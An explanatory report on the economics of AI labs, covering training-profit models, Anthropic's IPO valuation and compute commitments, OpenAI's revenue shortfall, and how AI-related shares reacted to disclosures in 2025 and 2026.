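With three labs and an elasticity of 1, the margin is 33 percent, which is too low to cover the cost of training for a lab that spends half its compute on it. A margin above 50 percent requires an elasticity below about 0.67. Amodei expects AI models to differ more than cloud services do, which would allow higher margins than this formula gives.

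### How much training would maximise profit?

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate how much a lab should spend on training if it has no competitors. The lab chooses the number of parameters *n*, the number of training tokens *d* and the number of tokens it sells, *t*:

**profit = t × (ω f(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt) / E**

The lab's revenue depends on what customers will pay for a token, which is at most ω f(q) for a model of quality *q*, and the price falls by δ with each additional token the lab sells. Its costs come from training, which takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, and serving, which takes two per parameter for each token sold. A dollar buys *E* operations.

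Increasing a model's size or its training data improves quality only if the other increases too. Doubling both improves quality by about 23 percent, quadruples the cost of training and doubles the cost of serving each token. A model's most profitable price is halfway between its serving cost and the most that any customer would pay. If these are $2 and $10 per million tokens, the lab charges $6.

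The best training budget depends mainly on how much more customers pay for better models, which Hao and Merrill describe with the parameter γ. At γ = −1, the highest price rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, their default, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to that price.

As hardware improves, the lab should train larger models on more data and spend more in total. But if it runs out of data, a larger model is no longer worth building, so cheaper hardware reduces the training bill.

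Hao and Merrill compare these predictions with actual trends. Each year, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing and training methods become three times as efficient. At γ = 0, profitable training spending can grow at most 4.1-fold a year. At γ = −1, they give a limit of 7.6-fold, although their formula gives about 8.6. Since training compute has grown fivefold a year, they conclude that labs are increasing it too fast unless γ is below about −0.77.

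That comparison mixes units, because the fivefold growth is in arithmetic operations and the limits are in dollars. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives spending growth of about 3.65-fold, which is below both limits. Spending below the limits isn't necessarily profitable, because they are only upper bounds and Hao and Merrill think the true values may be much lower. But if hardware stopped improving, fivefold growth in computing would require fivefold growth in spending, which exceeds the limit even at γ = −1.

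The model also gives reason to doubt Amodei's example. He told Collison that customers often value an AI model about ten times as highly if it cost ten times as much to train. In Hao and Merrill's model, a training budget ten times as large improves quality by only about 41 percent if hardware and methods stay the same. Even at γ = −1, that improvement only roughly doubles revenue. The rest of a tenfold increase in revenue would have to come from better hardware and methods, or from demand that grows faster than Hao and Merrill allow.

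### Could a lab stop training?

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* (2026) argues that labs could live on their serving income without new funding. If half of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026 went to training, stopping training would have turned its $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $4.4 billion. OpenAI would have needed deeper cuts in 2025, since eliminating its estimated $15 billion of research and development spending would only have reduced its operating loss from $20.9 billion to about $6 billion.

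A lab that stops training still has to pay for the chips it has reserved, but it can use them to serve customers or rent them out. The economist Brad DeLong writes that xAI, Facebook and Google were renting chips to Anthropic that they had originally set aside for training. Renting out chips works during a shortage, but rents would probably fall if several labs stopped training at once.

The main difficulty is that income from serving a model wouldn't last. Dubach points out that open-weight models might match a new model within six months. Anthropic plans to use AI to develop better AI and, according to Mowshowitz, warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if this fails.

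Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year in gross profit and spends $8 billion of it on training. If it continues indefinitely, the remaining $2 billion a year is worth $20 billion today at an interest rate of 10 percent. If it stops training, it keeps the whole $10 billion at first, but that profit shrinks as customers leave.

| Time for gross profit to halve after training stops | Value today of all future gross profit |
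|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.5 billion |
| 6 months | $6.7 billion |
| 1 year | $12.6 billion |
| 2 years | $22.4 billion |

Stopping is the better choice only if gross profit takes more than about 21 months to halve. It might fall that slowly if customers are slow to switch. Amodei told Collison that large companies use current models for only a fraction of the work the models can do, and that there would be billions of dollars in the rest even if models stopped improving. But once open-weight models are good enough for that work, the lab would have to compete with them on price.

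A lab that barely covers its training costs may do better to stop training. If training takes $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in gross profit, continuing is worth only $5 billion, and stopping is better if gross profit would then take more than about four and a half months to halve. If training costs more than the lab earns from serving, it can keep training only while investors pay the difference.

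## How much future profit do valuations and compute contracts assume?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the November 2026 offer price probably need its revenue to grow five- or sixfold by 2030, with a net margin of about 25 percent, to earn a reasonable return. Anthropic needs less growth than that to pay for its computing contracts, but it owes most of the money even if its customers leave.

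### From a share price to a revenue target

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Suppose an investor wants to earn 12 percent a year until the end of 2030, about four years later. The investor also expects the company to be worth 25 times its annual net profit by then, a ratio known as the earnings multiple. If Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares, the whole return has to come from growth in the company's value:

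**revenue needed = value today × (1 + required return)^years / (earnings multiple × net margin)**

After four years, Anthropic has to be worth $2.36 trillion. At a valuation of 25 times annual net profit, that requires $94 billion in profit, or $378 billion in revenue at a 25 percent net margin. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $68 billion a year.

| Net margin in 2030 | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
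|---|---|---|
| 35% | $270 billion | 41% |
| 25% | $378 billion | 54% |
| 15% | $629 billion | 75% |

If the margin is 15 percent instead of 25, Anthropic needs two-thirds more revenue. If its revenue is still $378 billion, the company is worth $0.9 trillion today, 40 percent less than investors paid. A multiple of 15 instead of 25 would have the same effect. Issuing new shares also raises the required revenue, because the investor then owns a smaller part of the company. If the number of shares grows by 3 percent a year, the required revenue rises from $378 billion to $425 billion.

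Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At a 25 percent margin, the opening price required 2030 revenue of $506 billion, and the closing price required $441 billion.

Before the listing, bankers and investors mostly looked at 2028. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reports that they valued Anthropic at a multiple of forecast revenue, which the company projected at $190 billion to $200 billion for that year. A revenue multiple leaves out how much of the revenue becomes profit. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a calculator that also includes a profit margin and an earnings multiple. With revenue of $195 billion, a margin of 25 percent and a multiple of 25, Anthropic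 would be worth $1.22 trillion in 2028, less than at its listing. For a buyer at $1.5 trillion to earn 12 percent a year until then, other investors would have to pay 39 times Anthropic's 2028 profit, which they would do only if they expected rapid growth to continue well beyond that year.

### PitchBook's thresholds

PitchBook did a similar calculation in June 2026, when Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion. PitchBook used free cash flow instead of net profit, required a return of 12 percent a year and assumed that cash flow would grow by 3 percent a year after 2030. The standard formula for a steadily growing cash flow is then:

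**value at the end of 2030 = free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03)**

This makes the company worth 11.4 times its free cash flow. PitchBook concludes that a $965 billion valuation requires free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. With four years of discounting, the formula gives $133 billion, near the top of that range. PitchBook expects a mature company with a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent to turn 30 to 35 percent of its revenue into free cash flow, so the valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

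| Scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow as a share of revenue | 2030 revenue | Fair value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

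In PitchBook's bear case, fair value is 70 to 81 percent below $965 billion. PitchBook attributes this to a gross margin below 35 percent, but the scenario also cuts revenue by more than half. If revenue stayed on the path needed for $965 billion and only the cash flow margin fell to the bear case's level, fair value would drop by about 46 percent.

PitchBook's "gross margin" is also unusual because it subtracts all computing costs, including training. By that measure, Anthropic's margin was 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 percent in the third. A conventional gross margin would be much higher. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, which implies a margin of 85 percent, the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate. But the same article gives $9.7 billion for research computing. Together these exceed the $9 billion Anthropic reported for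 all compute and infrastructure, so the article's figures must include other expenses or count some costs differently.

PitchBook acknowledges that its assumption about growth after 2030 makes its estimates cautious. If Anthropic were still growing fast in 2030 and investors paid 25 times its free cash flow, a $965 billion valuation would require only about $61 billion of free cash flow. The assumption about other expenses is optimistic. A company with a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent that keeps 30 to 35 percent of revenue as free cash flow has only 10 to 15 cents of each dollar of revenue left for staff, sales, tax and equipment. In the third quarter, Anthropic's expenses other than compute and the donation charge took 33 cents of each dollar, though part of that was stock-based pay, which uses no cash.

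The $1.5 trillion listing falls within PitchBook's bull case. Under PitchBook's formula, that valuation requires free cash flow of about $206 billion in 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter margin was 13 percentage points below the bull case's minimum.

### What has Anthropic promised to pay?

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its November 2 filing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Eight days later, it raised the total to $900.9 billion in another filing. The table uses the newer payment schedule, as reported by EconoTimes.

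| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and about 1.8 times what it was then spending on compute. But Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, according to Tully, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these would cover the first year's bill almost three times.

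Anthropic's revenue has to grow to cover the payments in the following years. If it spends half of its revenue on compute, it needs average revenue of $234 billion a year to support payments of $117 billion a year. That is about 3.5 times its recent pace, but well below the $378 billion in the share price example. With revenue of $378 billion, half would be $189 billion for compute in 2030 alone, so Anthropic would probably have to sign more contracts to justify its share price. Mowshowitz also expects it to need more capacity.

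Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, revenue should cover the cost of the capacity about nine times out of ten. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Anthropic has signed large contracts since then.

### Which contracts can Anthropic cancel?

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, covers arrangements that haven't started and that carry a termination right or a condition. According to 吕, the conditions include the supplier obtaining finance, the facilities being ready and regulators giving approval. These terms protect Anthropic only in part, because if a supplier can't borrow enough to build a data centre, Anthropic may owe nothing but also gets no chips. The company warns that capacity could arrive late, shrink or become more expensive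 if lenders pull back.

Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the original prospectus and calculates that 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

The SpaceX contract is much more flexible. It would cost $37.5 billion from December 2026 to May 2029, but Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so it is never committed to more than about $3.75 billion. PitchBook estimates that leaving suddenly would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion, because Anthropic would need duplicate capacity while it moved its work elsewhere.

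Other deals commit Anthropic for much longer. Cape Fear Advisors describes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Kentucky, due to open in 2027 and 2028. The chips installed at the start will probably be obsolete long before the lease ends, so Anthropic will have to pay for replacements as well. In another deal, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

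OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and hasn't published a comparable schedule. 吕 reports that OpenAI has lowered its target valuation for a new funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. To justify the lower valuation with the same required return, multiple and margin as in the Anthropic example, OpenAI would need revenue of $315 billion in 2030, almost eight times its recent pace of $40 billion a year.

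### How much revenue would repay the data centres?

Cloud companies have to earn back their data-centre spending from the labs and other customers. Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales were $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to other buyers. At that rate, if chips and related equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, as Tully estimates, the largest cloud companies are spending roughly $300 billion a year on data centres with Nvidia chips, and all buyers together roughly $538 billion.

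The table shows the estimated income needed to repay this spending with a 10 percent return, if the equipment earns money for five years and the buildings for 15. The last row assumes labs rent all the capacity and spend half their revenue on it.

| | Largest cloud companies | All buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending per year | $300 billion | $538 billion |
| Yearly income needed to repay one year's spending | $71 billion | $128 billion |
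| Yearly income needed after five years at this pace | $357 billion | $638 billion |
| Yearly lab revenue needed to provide that income | $713 billion | $1.28 trillion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualized, so $1.28 trillion a year would be about 12 times as much.

The estimate leaves out electricity, staff, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, all of which would raise the total. But cloud companies also use AI chips for their own search engines, advertising and software, and higher sales of those products can cover the cost of those chips. AI labs could therefore need far less than $1.28 trillion in revenue.

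### Can revenue grow that much?

The optimists' best evidence is Anthropic's growth. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each pay it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. The share price has risen more slowly than sales. Investors valued Anthropic at 20.5 times its annualised revenue in June, by PitchBook's figures, and at about 19 times at the listing, based on Sacra's revenue estimate for the end of October.

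PitchBook also estimates that existing customers spend 40 percent more each year. If that continued for four years, their spending alone would raise Anthropic's revenue to about $260 billion. There is plenty of work for AI to do. Anthropic values the output of knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year in its prospectus, and $378 billion is less than 1 percent of that. But Lorica points out that the value of the work is not the same as the revenue available to labs.

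Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) gives three reasons: Anthropic was short of computing capacity, OpenAI gained market share, and some businesses switched to cheaper open models. More chips would solve only the first problem. Anthropic was willing to pay extra for short-term compute, which suggests that the shortage was real, but the accounts don't show how much revenue Anthropic lost because of it.

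Revenue in 2030 depends heavily on how quickly growth fades. The table starts with quarterly growth of 47 percent, the third-quarter rate, and reduces that rate by a constant proportion each quarter.

| Each quarter's growth rate compared with the one before | 2030 revenue |
|---|---|
| One-third, as in the third quarter | $85 billion |
| 75% | $242 billion |
| 80% | $354 billion |
| 85% | $615 billion |

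A small change in how quickly growth slows determines whether the company roughly justifies its listing price, falls far short of it, or easily exceeds it. Seven quarters of accounts are too few to tell which will happen.

Professional valuations differ even more. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, values Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. His estimate assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5 percent and a required return of 9.74 percent. Anthropic would then have an operating profit of $275 billion a year, slightly more than Nvidia's current annualized net profit. Damodaran's scenarios for 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

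At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic may be worth $144 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). It calculates that the $2 trillion valuation expected in October would have required Anthropic to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035. But $144 billion is only $22 billion more than the cash and short-term investments Anthropic already had, so the estimate implies that one of the fastest-growing businesses in history is worth little beyond those holdings.

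Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to such valuations altogether. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast them for so new an industry. He jokes that the gap between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes from assuming permanent growth of 3 or 3.5 percent. In PitchBook's formula, that change adds only about 6 percent. The revenue forecast matters much more, which strengthens his main point.

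Cape Fear Advisors calculates what a buyer at a price of $2 trillion would earn under two forecasts of next year's revenue. It assumes that revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a similar size. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and revenue is $82 billion next year, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5 percent available on US government bonds. If revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year.

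At the $1.5 trillion offer price, each of these returns would be about three percentage points higher. The lower forecast also looks too pessimistic for next year, since Sacra put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion by the end of October. Even so, a buyer who wants 12 percent a year needs revenue well above $82 billion, and then a decade of growth that few companies of that size have matched.

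## Which disclosures have shaken investors, and how did markets react?

Several disclosures since January 2025 have set off sharp falls in AI shares, and companies that sell chips and computing capacity have usually lost the most. On December 4, 2026, those suppliers' shares fell sharply on news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, but Anthropic's shares rose. Investors seem to have lost more confidence in OpenAI and the companies that depend on its spending than in AI revenue as a whole.

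### How news changes a valuation

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it moves when news differs from their expectations. Rearranging the earlier formula for required revenue gives a company's value today:

**value today = future revenue × net margin × earnings multiple / (1 + required return)^years**

Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $50 billion. Investors expect revenue to grow 50 percent a year for four years, with a net margin of 25 percent at the end. They think the lab will then be worth 25 times its annual profit, and they want a return of 12 percent a year. The table shows how different kinds of news would change the lab's value.

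| News | New assumption | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,005 billion | – |
| Demand grows more slowly | Growth of 40 percent a year | $763 billion | −24% |
| Price cuts reduce profit | Net margin of 20 percent | $804 billion | −20% |
| Interest rates rise | Return of 13 percent, multiple of 22 | $854 billion | −15% |
| A rival takes customers | A fifth less revenue in the fourth year | $804 billion | −20% |

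Higher interest rates reduce the value of shares in two ways. Today's investors want a higher return, and the people who buy the shares from them in four years will want one too, so those buyers will pay less for the same profit.

Other companies' share prices help distinguish these cases. If customers want less AI than expected, shares in rival labs and chip makers should fall too. If a rival has won the customers, its shares should rise and chip makers' shares should barely move, since the rival still needs chips to serve the tokens. Higher interest rates should push down most shares, including those of companies unrelated to AI. A price war reduces every lab's margin but can help chip makers if cheaper tokens increase use enough.

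Debt magnifies all of these effects. If a neocloud owns data centres worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion, its shares are worth $40 billion. A 10 percent fall in the value of the data centres then cuts the value of the shares by 25 percent.

### Why a filing can move prices more than a leak

Investors adjust their estimates more when they trust the source. A standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new report is:

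**new estimate = old estimate + w × (reported figure − old estimate)**

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and depends on how uncertain the old estimate and the report are:

**w = (uncertainty of old estimate)² / [(uncertainty of old estimate)² + (uncertainty of report)²]**

Suppose investors think a lab's annualised revenue is $60 billion, give or take $10 billion, and a report puts it at $50 billion. If the report is a leak that could also be wrong by $10 billion, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate falls to $55 billion. If it is a filing accurate to within $2 billion, *w* is 0.96 and the estimate falls to $50.4 billion.

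Filings deserve more trust than press reports because investors can sue a company and its directors over false statements in an American prospectus, and an outside auditor checks the full-year accounts. Anthropic's 2026 figures were unaudited, but the company was legally liable for them. Filings also define their terms, unlike the September 2026 press reports that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion.

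Investors also give good figures more weight when they appear in a filing, so accounts can reassure them. Even mediocre figures can raise a share price if investors had feared much worse.

A leak can still move markets a lot if it shows whether a business is growing. If a company calculates its revenue the same way at two different dates and gets the same figure, growth has probably stopped, even if nobody outside the company knows the method.

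### DeepSeek and Nvidia, January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's o1. A few weeks earlier, it had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, used about $5.6 million of chip time. Both facts had been public for at least a week when Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday, January 27, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's U.S. download chart. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

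Investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips than expected. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, also fell 17 percent, and Constellation Energy, which had expected to sell more electricity to data centres, fell 21 percent. Apple and Meta stood to gain from cheaper models, and their shares rose. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost only 1.5 percent.

Nvidia regained a little under half of the loss the next day, but its shares didn't return to their earlier price until June, partly because new American tariffs pushed down the whole market in the spring. The fear about demand for chips was wrong, as Nvidia's revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to almost three times that in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

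Investors had better reason to worry about the labs' prices. By August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, and closed labs were cutting prices sharply. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in January 2025, so the market's reaction showed up mainly in their suppliers' shares.

### Debt and depreciation, late 2025

In the autumn of 2025, investors began to worry about how companies were paying for their data centres. Meta and Alphabet both raised their spending plans on October 29. The next day, Meta's shares fell 11 percent and Alphabet's rose about 2.5 percent. Alphabet rents out AI chips through its cloud business, so it could point to customers paying for the extra capacity. Meta had no cloud business and had to earn back the spending through advertising and future products.

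In November, Burry added to these doubts by claiming that cloud companies were writing off their chips too slowly. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell about 8 percent from its record in late October to November 20.

Oracle's shares fell more than most. They had risen 36 percent on September 10, after the company announced an enormous backlog of orders. Most came from one customer, OpenAI, which had signed a data-centre deal worth $300 billion. Oracle had to borrow heavily to build the data centres before OpenAI would pay for them. After the market closed on December 10, Oracle raised its planned capital spending for the year by $15 billion. Its shares fell 11 percent the next day, to about 40 percent below their September peak.

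The S&P 500 closed at a record high on the day Oracle's shares fell. Investors were still paying high prices for most American companies, but no longer treated a large contract with OpenAI as good news in itself. Nvidia's shares recovered from the DeepSeek fall within months, whereas Oracle's were at their lowest in more than three years by December 2026. Nvidia gets paid soon after it delivers its chips, while Oracle has to collect from OpenAI for years to repay what it borrowed.

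### Anthropic's filings and listing

Anthropic's filings of October 26 and November 2, 2026, gave investors financial accounts in place of leaked figures. Investors had been discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion, but 吕 reports that by early November some were considering about $1.5 trillion. A lower valuation was a reasonable response to the second filing, which had just shown slower growth and an operating loss.

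The filings probably weren't the only cause. 吕 also mentions falling technology shares and the rising cost of borrowing for data centres. OpenAI cut its target valuation by 11 percent without publishing any accounts. If the general market caused a similar drop at Anthropic, the filings could account for a bit more than half of its 25 percent drop.

Demand for Anthropic's shares then exceeded its bankers' expectations. The shares sold for $83, above the price range of $70 to $78, which had valued the company at roughly $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. On November 19, their first day of trading, they rose as much as 34 percent and closed 17 percent above the offer price. Major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

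The first-day gain is weaker evidence of optimism than a 17 percent rise in an established company's shares would be. Banks usually price new shares low enough to be sure of selling them all, and American listings since 1980 have risen by an average of nearly 20 percent on their first day. The offer price is more informative, because investors agreed to pay more than the top of the range after reading about the third-quarter loss.

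The listing did little to lift other AI shares. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, fell as much as 16.6 percent in Tokyo the next day, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026).

Anthropic's own shares soon lost all of their gains. They closed below $83 as late as November 25, then climbed to $121.04 on December 3, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports. In six trading days, they rose nearly 50 percent from their lowest close. Anthropic couldn't have published new quarterly results in that time, because the quarter hadn't ended.

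At $121.04 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion, using the share count behind its $1.5 trillion listing value. MarketWatch's figure of $1.58 trillion must use a smaller share count. On the listing share count, Anthropic had passed the $2 trillion valuation that investors had backed away from a month earlier, though the accounts that had apparently put them off were still the latest available.

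### OpenAI misses its target

Late on December 3, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about 20 percent below its internal forecast (summarised in 박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). The newspaper's sources blamed a weak response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and said that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company had hoped.

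Investors already knew the $50 billion figure. According to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had given roughly the same number for the end of September, after a quarter in which revenue grew almost 50 percent. Investors now learned that revenue hadn't grown since. A 20 percent shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion, so OpenAI had been counting on growth of about 25 percent in the fourth quarter.

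How much value a lab loses depends on whether its growth has paused or slowed for good, which investors can't tell from two months of data. The hypothetical lab with $50 billion of revenue would lose 6.5 percent of its value if growth stopped for two months and then returned to 50 percent a year, but 24 percent if growth dropped permanently to 40 percent a year.

*Asiatische Aktien tun sich schwer* (2026) reports that Asian technology shares fell on October 9 after an earlier OpenAI revenue figure came in lower than expected. 中财网's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) compares the November figure with the more than $70 billion that OpenAI had promised investors. That gap may be exaggerated, since the $70 billion reported in September counted partners' sales in full.

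Use can grow while revenue stays flat. After OpenAI halved the price of its Sol model in September, a customer who paid the list price and kept the same monthly budget could buy twice as many tokens. Price cuts may therefore explain part of the stagnation in revenue. In that case, higher use would support demand for chips but wouldn't help OpenAI pay for them.

박 puts OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade, an average of more than $180 billion a year, or almost four times its annualised revenue. The company had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the cash would last almost three years, but its payments to suppliers are due to grow.

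OpenAI responded that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, Forlini reports. Advertising still makes up only about 6 percent of the total, and strong third-quarter growth does not rule out a stall in October and November.

### The sell-off of December 4

The table shows how shares closed the next day. Most figures come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* and Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026). The chip index figure comes from 中财网, and the technology sector figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

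| Shares or index | Change |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −12.2% |
| Nebius (neocloud) | −11.5% |
| Oracle (cloud company) | −9.5% |
| AMD (chip maker) | About −8% |
| Nvidia (chip maker) | −7.8% |
| Intel (chip maker) | About −7% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −6.4% |
| Technology sector of the S&P 500 | −3.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

Forlini described Anthropic's shares as roughly flat, but that was in the middle of the afternoon, and they rose before the close.

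The day was bad for AI suppliers but not exceptional for the market. The S&P 500 was heading for its worst day in two weeks, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). AI shares had been weak for months. The S&P 500 was down 5.5 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 8.8 percent from their September 4 closes, which are given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as strong jobs report boosts rate hike bets* (2026).

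The OpenAI report's effect is clearest in Asian trading, because markets there were open before most of the day's other news. *MÄRKTE ASIEN/OpenAI-Umsatzentwicklung schickt Börsen auf Talfahrt* (Gosenheimer, 2026) reports that they started higher and then fell. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that SoftBank went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss. Someone who bought at the day's high had lost 19 percent by the close.

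### Nvidia's troubles

Nvidia also faced bad news by the time American markets opened. The news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, treats the filing news as the main cause of the sell-off and the OpenAI news as a secondary one. A day earlier, senators had questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of its chips to China. An economist quoted by Kiplinger blamed the fall in Nvidia's shares on fears of stricter export controls.

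Nvidia confirmed the delay only after the market had closed. It admitted to "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting (Bomey, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, 2026), and its shares then fell further (MarketWatch, *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). The earlier 7.8 percent fall therefore reflects the expectation of a late filing but not the reason for it. Nvidia has also said that an audit of its controls by the accounting firm PwC no longer holds (Dina, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, 2026).

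By the earlier rule, investors now have reason to give Nvidia's reported figures less weight. This matters beyond Nvidia because its sales are among the most widely used evidence of AI spending. But weak controls don't mean the sales figures are wrong.

Nvidia's late filing doesn't seem to explain the whole sell-off, because its competitors AMD and Intel had no such problem and fell by similar amounts. If investors had doubted only Nvidia's accounts, some might have bought its rivals' shares instead. Stricter export controls could hurt all three companies, so the China hearing may explain part of their losses. It explains little of the fall at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out chips and might benefit if Nvidia had to sell more of them outside China.

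### Interest rates and the rest of the market

Expected interest rates and bond yields fell, which should have helped share prices. A government report that morning showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Investors still expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its interest rate the following week, but they now expected two further increases in 2027 instead of three. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 5.08 to 5.02 percent, according to Xinhua.

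If the required return for the hypothetical lab falls by 0.06 percentage points and nothing else changes, the lab's value rises by only about 0.2 percent. High interest rates have probably made investors less patient with companies whose profits lie far in the future, but that was already true the day before.

Some of the selling may have come from a general wish to avoid risk. Bitcoin fell more than 4 percent to its lowest price in two and a half years, though 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026) attributes this partly to progress in quantum computing, which might one day break Bitcoin's cryptography. But drug makers' shares rose. An hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to the Associated Press, although the index had lost 1.5 percent. A general fear about interest rates or the economy would usually have pulled down more companies.

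### One company, its suppliers or AI as a whole?

Investors seem to have worried about demand for rented chips in general, not only about OpenAI. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave rely on OpenAI, so doubts about it alone could explain their losses. But Nebius, whose biggest contract announced in 2025 was with Microsoft, fell almost as much as CoreWeave. OpenAI is such a large buyer that any cut in its spending could reduce rents for every neocloud, including those that have never dealt with it.

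Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thinks demand has probably shifted from OpenAI to its rivals rather than collapsed, because Anthropic's revenue is still growing well. A loss of confidence in all AI revenue should have hurt Anthropic too. Forlini reports that Google's latest model and Amazon's first open-weight model have also been well received, so OpenAI may have lost sales to several companies.

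Anthropic's gain is less convincing evidence than it looks. On the evening of December 3, Nasdaq announced that on December 21 Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies. Funds that track the index have to buy the shares, which gave other investors a reason to buy them first. Anthropic's shares had also risen by an average of almost 7 percent a day over the previous six sessions, so another 4 percent was not unusual. Anthropic's latest accounts end in September, so nobody outside the company can check whether it won the customers OpenAI had been counting on.

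If customers are only moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, that shift alone doesn't explain the large losses among chip suppliers. Anthropic also rents chips, so it could use some of the capacity that OpenAI doesn't need. But it has its own contracts with other suppliers, and a neocloud might have to accept a lower rent from a new customer. Because of the neocloud's debt, even a modest fall in expected rent would cause a large fall in its share price.

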